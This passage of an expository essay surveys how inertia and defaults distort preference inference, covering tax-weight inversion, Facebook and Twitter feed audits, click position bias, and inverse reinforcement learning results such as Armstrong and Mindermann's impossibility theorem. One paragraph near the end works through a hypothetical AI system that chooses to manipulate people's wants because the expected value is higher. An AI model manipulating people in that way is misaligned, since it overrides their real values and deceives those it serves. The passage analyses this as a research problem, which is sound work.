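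The implied weights can change even when nobody has made a decision. Suppose a country keeps its top tax rate at 42.5% while top incomes become more concentrated, so that the Pareto parameter a falls from 2 to 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.25, the implied weight on top earners rises from 0.63 to 0.72. The government appears to care more about the rich, although only the distribution of income has changed.

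Pension researchers could separate preference from inertia by comparing employees under two defaults, but a country has only one tax code at a time. Temporary provisions are the closest substitute for that comparison. A tax credit that expires unless legislators renew it reverses the usual default, so a vote to renew it is much better evidence of approval than the survival of a permanent credit.

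Defenders of the method can reply that a rule that has lasted for decades has survived many chances of repeal. Lockwood and Weinzierl similarly argue that Americans debate income tax so often and so prominently that the resulting policy may well reflect what the public wants. The top rate, for example, is often a major issue in presidential elections.

A rule's survival is stronger evidence that legislators approve of it when a rule they disliked would probably have been repealed. Suppose we initially think legislators are equally likely to approve or disapprove of a rule, and that a rule they approve of has a 1% chance of repeal each year. If obstacles to change keep the chance of repeal for a disliked rule at 5% a year, then 90% of approved rules and 60% of disliked ones survive ten years. Survival should therefore raise our confidence that legislators approve of a rule only from 50% to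 60%. If a disliked rule has a 30% chance of repeal each year, only 3% last ten years, and our confidence should rise to 97%.

The calculation assumes that each year brings an independent chance of repeal. If the same committee blocks every attempt, surviving ten years is little more evidence of approval than surviving one. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* that the American system favours doing nothing over change. If so, the survival of an American law is weaker evidence of approval than the survival of a similar law in a system where a simple majority can repeal it.

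The argument from survival also works only if legislators know what they are keeping. Most know the top rate of income tax, so the argument has some force there. It is much weaker for the high Dutch weight on middle earners, which arises from the shape of the income distribution and from how taxes and several separate subsidies combine. Politicians can debate each subsidy for years without noticing the resulting weight. Jacobs and colleagues add that politicians may confuse marginal tax rates, which apply to the next euro earned, with average ones, in which case the weights would not reveal their true preferences.

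A paper from the French research institute IPP (2021) studies reforms to the existing tax schedule instead of treating the whole system as a choice. It calls a reform politically feasible if it makes a majority of people financially better off. If such a reform is available for years and nobody passes it, either the majority cares about more than its own income or something other than majority approval is keeping the old system in place.

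In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) separate people's views about how the government should value others from the political weight of the group they belong to. A low weight on the poor could then mean either that most people care little about them or that those who care have little influence. But Le Grand and colleagues still extend the inverse-optimum method to infer both from a country's taxes and public debt. To allow for inertia as well, they would need evidence of how often governments manage to repeal taxes they dislike.

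## Social media feeds trained on automatic clicks

Social media algorithms rank posts by predicting how likely a user is to like, comment on or linger over each one, based on what that user and others have done before. If people scroll without thinking, the feed may come to favour things that none of them has decided to favour. Researchers have checked this on working systems by comparing what people say they want to see with what their feeds show them.

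### Two algorithms at Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. On video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while research assistants noted the first 60 posts in each feed and the apparent race of the people who wrote them. The users rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each person's post. For 436 of the users, the assistants also noted the first 60 friend suggestions, and these users rated how familiar each suggested person was.

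When users wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed placed the one by someone of their own race 1.19 places higher on average. This raised a post's chance of appearing in the top ten from about 17% to 19%. A post rose 1.69 places when the user's desire to see it increased by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a user's ratings varied). Having an author of the user's own race therefore raised a post as much as 0.7 standard deviations of interest. People You May Know showed no detectable bias, and the margin of error rules out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.2 places.

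The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The difference in friend suggestions was only about a fifth of a place, but this sample was smaller, and the true advantage could have been as large as 0.84 places.

When rating posts, American News Feed users put 25.1% of those by friends of their own race, and 24.9% of those by other friends, in the quarter they most wanted to see. These ratings don't support the conclusion that users give less weight to friends of another race, which an analyst would reach by treating News Feed's ranking as a record of what users care about. Some users may have hidden a prejudice, but they would have had to keep track of their ratings by race. When the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, nobody mentioned race.

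### Why the two algorithms might differ

Agan and colleagues argue that people react to posts automatically, which gives stereotypes and gut responses more influence, but think before adding a friend. In a separate survey, 300 people described choosing friends as more deliberate than reacting to posts on all nine measures. If automatic behaviour causes the bias, an algorithm trained on scrolling should pick up more of it than one trained on friend requests. A prejudice that users held on reflection would probably have affected both algorithms.

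However, the survey difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index, and the algorithms differ in other ways. Friend suggestions may depend more on shared contacts than on a user's clicks. People may also react most to posts by their closest friends, who often share their race. Agan and colleagues found that the bias remained when they set relatives aside, but close friends who are not relatives could have a similar effect. They acknowledge that they cannot see how Facebook's algorithms work and that the comparison does not cleanly isolate automatic behaviour.

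The difference between the rating questions is a less convincing explanation. One was about familiarity with a suggested friend and the other was about wanting to see a post, but the average rankings show the same contrast before any adjustment for ratings.

### Choosing films under time pressure

To isolate the effect of automatic behaviour, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. They randomly gave each recommender a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The unhurried participants were about one percentage point more likely to choose a film if the recommender shared their race or gender, and the hurried ones were about three points more likely. An algorithm trained on the unhurried choices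 ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than the rest, and one trained on the hurried choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the effect of time pressure on participants' choices. They favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 when hurried, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithms trained on those choices ranked own-group recommendations 1.9 places higher in the unhurried condition and 3.3 places higher in the hurried one.

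Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out individual quirks, which makes a small bias easier to detect, and that ranking magnifies the bias. If people are even slightly more likely to choose one kind of film, a ranking can put all such films above otherwise similar ones. This could explain why both algorithms were biased, but not why the one trained on hurried choices was more biased even though the hurried men themselves were not. Chance differences in the training data might explain this. Only one of the two laboratory experiments therefore provides evidence that haste makes people more biased. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan et al. (2025) plan two larger versions with 1,600 white men each. One version cuts the hurried group's time to a minute. The registration lists no results.

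### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan use the Facebook audit to illustrate what they call an inversion problem, in which the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record and that must be inferred from behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. She cannot resist crisps, so she has always kept just a few small bags in the house. Because she finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts very accurately what she will eat, but she ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to.

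They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander needs a physical model of sound in water to convert an echo's return time into a distance, and recording more echoes does not remove that need. People more easily overlook the need for a model with clicks, because a click seems to mean something by itself.

More clicks do not help, for the same reason that a larger sample could not separate D from k. They may even make the problem worse if they come mostly from the quickest behaviours. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that large behavioural datasets disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Kleinberg et al. add that past clicks understate how much people like variety, because people explore too little. An algorithm will then infer that someone strongly prefers the familiar when she has just not tried much else, like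 many London commuters before the strike.

The same problem affects algorithms that learn from experts. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. An algorithm trained to predict radiologists' diagnoses will also learn from those they made when tired, and Kleinberg et al. know of no medical algorithm that accounts for this.

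### Position bias in search results

Search engineers have had some success inferring what people prefer from their clicks, despite people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear further down. The order of the results works like a default, since someone who doesn't look further chooses from whatever the search engine put first.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked searchers' eyes and compared their clicks with people's judgements of how relevant each result was. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". A click is poor evidence that a result is good in absolute terms, but better evidence of how it compares with others. Someone who passes over the first result and clicks the third has rejected the default, so her choice is more informative, as is a registered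 objection to organ donation where consent is presumed.

*Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) describes a common way to correct for position:

P(click) = P(looking at that position) × P(clicking after looking)

Suppose a page gets three times as many clicks in first place as in third. If position affects only whether people look, they must look at first place three times as often. Now suppose one page gets clicks from 30% of searchers in first place and another gets clicks from 15% in third. The second page would have got 45% in first place, so it is the better result. This comparison resembles the one between employees hired under two pension defaults. The paper also found that the strength of position bias depends on what people search for, so a single average correction would be wrong for many searches.

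Position bias is relatively easy to correct because a company can change the order of its results and researchers can observe where people look. But the correction removes only the effect of position, and a lurid headline may attract automatic clicks wherever it appears.

Without a correction, an item's position can also compound other biases. In a third film experiment, Agan and colleagues showed some participants the recommendations in random order and others in an order set by an algorithm that had learned from hurried choices. The first group favoured recommenders like themselves by 0.8 percentage points, and the second by 4.3. A new algorithm trained on the second group's choices would learn a bias that the old ranking had partly created.

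### Comparing more and less deliberate behaviour

Kleinberg et al. suggest several ways to infer preferences from behaviour. One is to compare the different kinds of behaviour that platforms record, some of which are more automatic than others. If users linger over a type of post but seldom read it to the end or comment on it, the lingering may not reflect what they want. Psychologists' questionnaires can measure how automatic each behaviour is.

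In an invented example, lingering on a post scores 8 out of 10 for automaticity and commenting scores 4. When the post is by a friend of the user's own race, the log-odds are 0.6 higher for lingering and 0.4 higher for commenting. If this gap kept shrinking at the same rate as automaticity fell, it would be 0.2 for a fully deliberate choice, which scores 0. But it could level off at 0.4, which would suggest a real preference, or fall faster and reach zero. Kleinberg et al. concede that data alone cannot decide between these possibilities, because no recorded behaviour scores below 4. Extrapolating further requires a mathematical model of how automaticity produces bias, and most psychological theories predict only the direction of an effect, not its size.

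The method also assumes that more deliberate behaviour is closer to what people value, but evidence from X, formerly Twitter, suggests that this is not always true. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They scored the match between the two rankings of values from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts favoured values that were slightly opposed to the users' own, at −0.15.

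As in the Facebook audit, people's considered choices about whom to follow matched their stated values better than the ranking did. Likes and reposts also matched users' values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not match them, scoring −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, even though writing a reply takes more thought than pressing a button. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to confront them. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with posts she hates may be shown more of them.

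This explanation is tentative because the engagement figures come from only 149 people, and 6.8% of their reactions were replies. Still, it shows that an analyst needs to know what a behaviour expresses as well as how automatic it is.

### Asking a small sample of users

As another remedy, Agan and colleagues propose asking a small sample of users to rate how much they want to see posts, training an algorithm to predict where those ratings diverge from clicks, and correcting everyone's rankings accordingly. The company would not need to know in advance which groups the bias affects. The method works only if the survey covers enough kinds of users and posts, and if the relationship between clicks and wishes stays stable.

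Meta already does something similar with short videos on Facebook. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests, and uses the answers to train a small model on top of its main ranking system. When the company's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

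These results suggest that a company can give people more of what they say interests them without losing their attention. But a viewer may truthfully answer that celebrity gossip matches her interests and still wish she watched less of it, and Meta's question does not cover that wish. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that algorithms cannot infer such wishes about one's own preferences from behaviour, and that a recommender meant to respect them would almost have to ask.

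Survey answers have their own weaknesses. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do, which is a good reason to ask them. But it also cites evidence that people rate the same item differently at different times, and that their ratings move towards a predicted rating if they see one. A company that displays its prediction next to the survey question would therefore partly measure its own influence.

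Finally, Kleinberg et al. recommend accepting a range of possible preferences when the evidence does not support a single figure, as Goldin and Reck did for pension enrolment. Whoever stocks the pantry could confidently order more fruit while accepting that the empty crisp packets could reflect either enjoyment or temptation. They might keep buying small bags of crisps until they had better evidence.

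### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far Twitter's ranking departed from users' stated wishes. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

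Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement contains some information about what people want. But for political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with tweets in chronological order. An analyst who measured preference by time spent would have missed users' preference for the most recent political tweets.

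Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated most highly. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could therefore shield people from criticism of their own side while still showing them attacks on their opponents.

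On Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference would have increased the share of posts by people of another race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, correcting for it as an automatic bias would override a preference that users hold on reflection. A company might still have good reasons to show people civil posts from their political opponents, but it could not claim that users had asked for them.

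The choice of tweets may have exaggerated this drawback. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so users had little chance to choose respectful posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring those less hostile towards political opponents, the feeds contained much less hostility and did not show users more from their own side.

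A field experiment gives further reason to think that feeds can change without making people enjoy them less. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks. Diversified feeds reduced toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform.

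### Leaving users to correct the feed

Users can also try to correct a feed by ignoring posts they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses mathematically how hard this is. In the model, a user decides rationally whether to start watching something, but impulse determines how long she continues. The algorithm uses accurate information about users' behaviour to maximise viewing time.

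Suppose that tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four. If she watches everything she is offered, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour the tempting videos. To get the useful ones, she has to refuse the tempting ones more than 60% of the time, which brings their average below four minutes per offer. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, so the others end up with the tempting videos.

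Even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click with no other benefit, can greatly reduce how far ahead a user needs to look. She can keep watching a video and still show that she doesn't want it. But Shirali's model assumes that users understand how their choices affect the feed, and many real users may never think about it.

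## Inverse reinforcement learning when the model leaves out inertia

Google's route planner and the models of antibiotic treatment both use inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, and a programmer normally supplies the reward as a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the formula.

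### How the algorithm works

The analyst first describes the situation as a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. For a donor register, the states could be "registered" and "not registered", and the actions "file a form" and "do nothing". The rules differ between countries. Doing nothing makes an Austrian a donor but leaves a German off the register.

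Each state has a reward, which analysts usually assume is a weighted sum of features:

reward = w1 × (a stranger may live) + w2 × (my body stays intact) + w3 × (my family has to decide)

The algorithm has to find the moral weights discussed in earlier sections. For any trial set of weights, it calculates each action's value, Q, by adding the immediate reward to the rewards expected later. Later rewards count for less, for example 0.95 times as much for each year of delay.

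The algorithm also needs an assumption about how these values lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2023) list the three most common in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The optimality model assumes that people always take the action with the highest Q. The Boltzmann model makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where β is lower for people who choose more erratically. With two actions and β set to 1, this is the noisy-choice formula, where D is the difference between the two Q values. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying what they do.

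The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights. It calculates how probable the recorded actions are under those weights, then adjusts the weights to make the actions more probable. If people end up with more of some feature than the weights predict, it raises that feature's weight. It stops when its predictions match the records.

### The donor registers as data

Suppose the algorithm receives the organ donation consent rates published in 2003, 99.98% for Austria and 12% for Germany, and treats each person's consent status as a choice. The log-odds of consenting are 8.5 in Austria and −2.0 in Germany, so an Austrian's odds are about 37,000 times a German's. If the algorithm assumes that people in both countries put 3 units of value on keeping their bodies intact, it infers that a stranger's life is worth 11.5 units to an Austrian and 1 to a German.

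Adding a default term, k, changes the calculation. The Austrian default pulls towards consent and the German one away from it, so

Austrian D + k = 8.5

German D − k = −2.0

There are two equations and three unknowns, and every row of this table fits the registers perfectly:

| k | Austrian D | German D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 5.25 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

If k is 5.25, the two countries have identical preferences. If it is any larger, Germans are the keener donors.

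An algorithm will usually still return a single answer, because its designers have given it a prior, an initial belief about which parameter values are likely. A common prior favours values close to zero. If the prior also favours a k about as large as the two preferences, the best fit is a k of 3.5, with preferences of 5.0 and 1.5. If it favours a k about a third as large, the best fit is a k of about 1, with preferences of 7.6 and −1.0. On the first estimate, 82% of Germans would consent if nothing were preset; on the second, only 26% would. Both estimates use the same registers, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

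### Any behaviour fits any goal

Evidence from a change of default would help estimate k, as it did for pension plans. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a deeper ambiguity would remain even if the algorithm knew what a person would do in every possible situation, including under either default.

One way to model a person is to divide her into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases. An algorithm that observes only her actions has to infer both. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is.

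Consider a woman who leaves every form alone, so that she is a donor under opt-out but not under opt-in. The natural explanation is that she has some view about donation and is prone to inertia. Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" explanations fit her behaviour just as well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her leave forms alone regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner is perfect. Leaving a form alone is worth 1 to her and filing it is worth 0.
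- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to generate the woman's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate explanations add only a few lines to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

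A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational, so behaviour alone does not settle what is rational.

Their result about opposite values does not depend on the conjecture. If someone wants to be a donor and plans in a certain way, we could predict the same actions by assuming that she hates the idea and plans in exactly the reverse way. Written as a program, the second explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't distinguish a person's values from their opposites by preferring simpler explanations.

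### Objections and useful assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against several proposed repairs. Penalising explanations that take long to compute does not help, because a program for a degenerate explanation can run about as fast as one for the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate explanation has one trivial half. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three examples above, but one could combine them, using one in some situations and another in the rest.

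A more substantial reply is that many biases may be efficient ways of using limited time and attention, which would make some planners more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea extremely difficult to apply in practice, and add that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so the theorem does not show that inferring values is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals and planners are reasonable, and that people can't have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

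The method of consistent choosers assumes that nobody cares which option is preset. Without this assumption, one could argue that people follow defaults because they enjoy leaving forms unchanged. Few people would take that explanation seriously, so the assumption is easy to accept. It is less safe where people follow a default because they trust whoever set it.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as though his is better. She might call because she wants his money and, judging by the cards, expects to win. She might also call because she wants him to win, hoping to seduce him, and his confidence makes her expect to lose. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would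 show which goal she had. For a donor register, the equivalent evidence would be whether someone had opened the government's letter, though an analyst would still need to assume something about what opening it meant.

The problem gets worse if the learner can influence the people it is learning from. Suppose an AI system can leave people alone and achieve 10 units of what they want, or manipulate them into wanting something easy to provide. It assigns a 5% probability to whatever they pursue after the manipulation being what they really value, in which case it can achieve 100 units. Otherwise it achieves 6. Manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, so the system chooses it. Setting a convenient default would be a mild form of manipulation.

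### Building biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added two departures from rationality to the model, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a short delay matters a great deal if it starts now and very little if it starts next month. In a simple version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person then takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes she switches to the $100.

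In their main example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started, so her behaviour makes little sense whether she preferred doughnuts or vegetarian food. The model can explain it if she wanted to eat at the café but did not foresee the temptation. Another character, Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

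Evans and colleagues' model can therefore infer a preference for the option someone chooses less often. In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking Beth's detour. A standard model infers that he prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café.

They compared these inferences with people's. After seeing evidence that Alice and Beth each preferred the café, 120 participants rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations for their routes. Without that evidence, people and the model ranked the same three kinds of explanation as most likely, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. In the example with three meals, 54% of 50 participants thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this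 as agreement with the model's 59%, but 27 people out of 50 is close to an even split. The result does show that many people don't just count visits.

Human judgement may be a poor standard for how an inference algorithm should treat inertia. In the experiments by Gershman and his colleagues, observers made little allowance for a commuter's habit unless the instructions mentioned it. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human judgement for evaluating such algorithms.

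### Adding defaults and habits

Evans and colleagues' model has no term for a default or a habit, but it can already represent procrastination. Suppose that filling in a form to leave the donor register takes a woman 10 units of effort, and that being off it would bring her 18 units of relief the next day. Acting today is worth −10 + 18/2 = −1 to her, so she doesn't. Today, she values acting tomorrow at −10/2 + 18/3 = 1, so she plans to do it then. The next day she faces the same calculation and puts it off again. Without hyperbolic discounting, her inaction would imply that she values leaving at less than 10 units, whereas this model allows for anything up to 20.

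Other causes of inertia need new terms in the model. Evans and colleagues write their agents as short programs, so an analyst could represent a default with one line that adds k to the preset option when the agent chooses, but not when the program calculates how good the outcome is. For habit, the amount added to an action could grow each time the agent takes that action in the same setting. For inattention, the program could let the agent consider its options only occasionally.

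The placement of these terms matters. If k is part of the reward, the algorithm treats keeping the default as something the person values, and an AI system that acts on the result will try to preserve the default. If k is part of the planner, the system can discount it. Both versions can fit the same records, so the analyst has to choose between them using other evidence or a normative assumption.

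### Learning the biases from data

An algorithm could try to learn how people depart from rationality instead of relying on a hand-written list of biases. Shah et al. (2019) tested this by learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

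Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions behind this work. Under the first, the algorithm starts with a planner close to the noisy-choice model and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Under the second, it learns the planner from examples in which what the person wants is already known. Either assumption avoids the impossibility theorem by ruling out most planners in advance.

The second could be useful for defaults. When households keep paying more than they need to for identical electricity, we can be fairly sure that they would prefer the lower price, so their behaviour shows how strongly the default affects them. That estimate is hard to apply elsewhere, because the effect of a default varies from one decision to another. Starting close to the noisy-choice model is riskier still where inertia is strong, because the true planner may be far from it.

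### Which errors are harmless

All these models will be wrong to some extent, so it helps to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best action as long as people take that action most often, however else they depart from the model. The model can therefore still identify the best action when a default pulls less strongly than people's preferences. The k of 0.36 from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's election example would mislead it only where people were nearly indifferent. But if 79% of Germans would consent when asked, as participants did in the online experiment, the opt-in default has made not consenting the most common action, and the model will wrongly infer that Germans prefer not to consent.

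Inferring a moral weight requires knowing how much better one option is than another, not just which is best. For this purpose, the only error the Boltzmann model can tolerate is a wrong value of β. If caseworkers choose more erratically than the analyst assumes, all their inferred weights shrink by the same factor, and an applicant's hour still counts twice as much as a client's. A default can change this ratio because it adds to the value of some options and not others. The optimality model, which assumes that people never make mistakes, can't tolerate any error.

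Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They measured the reward error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. For the Boltzmann model and many others, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce a reward error close to 1.

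If 50.5% of people choose A, the model infers a slight preference for A, with a D of 0.02. If the true figure is 49.5%, they slightly prefer B, so an error of one percentage point has reversed the ranking. The reversal overstates the harm because the scale does not measure how strong preferences are, and people who are nearly indifferent lose little if an AI system picks the wrong option.

Errors about how people discount future rewards are harder to dismiss. Suppose the algorithm assumes that people multiply next year's rewards by 0.95. It could add 950 units to a person's reward for joining a register and subtract 1,000 for being on it a year later. Under that assumption the two changes cancel out, so no behaviour could rule them out. If her true rate is 0.96, however, the later loss is worth 960 today, and the two changes add up to −10, which could outweigh everything she cares about.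 Skalse and Abate prove that any error in this rate, however small, can put the inferred reward about halfway along their scale or further.

The same holds for mistakes about an action's consequences. Some Dutch people thought that "no objection" left the decision to their relatives. An algorithm that uses the legal rule will count them as having chosen to donate.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them. For instance, an algorithm that favours small weights is unlikely to add and subtract a thousand units. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan et al. (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Adding an imperfect default term may therefore still be worthwhile, though it is not guaranteed to help.

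### Switching costs in economists' models

Economists have built similar models, called dynamic discrete choice models, for decades. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust explain that economists mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, while machine-learning researchers mainly want to train agents from examples. They describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Because these taxes had hardly varied, the researchers could not learn the effects of lower ones directly from past data. They instead estimated what drivers wanted and used those estimates to simulate other tax rates.

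That approach fails if the model mistakes a default for a preference. An algorithm that has learned a "preference" of 8.5 for Austrians will predict that 99.98% would still be donors if the country adopted an opt-in system. A poor prediction like this at least gives the analyst a chance to notice the mistake.

Economists often represent inertia as a switching cost, an amount a person loses whenever she changes option. In a single decision, this is equivalent to k. Over time it makes further predictions, because someone facing a real cost weighs it against future gains. Suppose joining a pension plan takes time and trouble worth $250 to an employee and gains her $100 a year. She should join if she expects to stay in the job for five years but not if she expects to leave after two. Someone who has never thought about the plan won't join in either case. If enrolment rises with how long people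 expect to stay, a real cost is a better explanation than inattention.

Even a correctly estimated switching cost can mislead an AI system that acts for people. It may reflect the effort of filling in the form or a dislike of the change itself. When people file their own forms, the effort and the change always occur together, so the records don't show which one deters them. An assistant that can file the form for someone removes the effort but not the dislike. If its model attributes the whole switching cost to dislike of the change, the assistant will keep her on a register she would happily leave if somebody else did the paperwork.

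### Treating common behaviour as ethical

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) propose using ordinary behaviour as a guide to ethics without first inferring what people want. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person's goal. Their agent has its own task and a record of what people do. It loses reward for actions that people almost never take, if it is more likely than people to take them. It gains reward for actions that people nearly always take, if it would otherwise neglect them.

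In one simulation, a robot had to fetch milk from the far corner of a grid containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The task rewarded only speed. The robot learned from records of simulated people, who avoided stepping on quiet babies and comforted nearby crying ones 95% of the time. The robot did both, and comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it planned its route better. The method also worked in two driving simulations, with injured cats to avoid and lost elderly people to rescue. But Wu and Lin wrote the ethical rules that the simulated people followed, so their experiments could not test whether common behaviour is ethical.

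Their method would absorb inertia readily, partly because it exaggerates majorities. With two possible actions and the settings they used, the algorithm calculates the odds that an action is the right one as

19^(number of people who took it − number who took the other)

If six people out of ten leave a schedule as the software set it, the odds are 19² = 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. The agent would turn a modest default effect into a near-universal rule. From the two donor registers, it would learn that objecting to donation is wrong in Austria and that signing up for it is wrong in Germany.

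Wu and Lin argue that using records from people with many different aims minimizes unethical biases. This may work for quirks of one activity, but a default that applies to everyone doesn't cancel out. The method is safer where the common action takes effort, as when drivers swerve to avoid an animal, since few people would do that merely because it was the easiest option.

### Treating the state of the world as evidence

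In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer values from the initial state of a robot's surroundings, without observing any actions. In one example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is intact although she has been walking around the room, so the robot concludes that she wants it intact. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* summarises the reasoning: "If she wanted the vase broken, she definitely would have broken it".

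For each candidate reward, the algorithm considers every way Alice could have behaved over some period and adds up the probabilities of those that would have left the room as it is. It then looks for the reward with the highest total. In simple simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase, and it learned to pick apples after seeing two in a basket. When the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked, the algorithm inferred nothing about it and the robot broke it. The robot avoided this mistake when the algorithm treated Alice's starting point as unknown.

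Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favour the status quo. People often do want the status quo, but the algorithm assumes that Alice was pursuing her goals the whole time. Suppose the robot finds a pile of old newspapers in the hall. If Alice didn't care about them and was equally likely to keep them or throw them out each week, the chance that they would still be there after ten weeks would be less than one in a thousand, so the robot will conclude that she wants to keep them.

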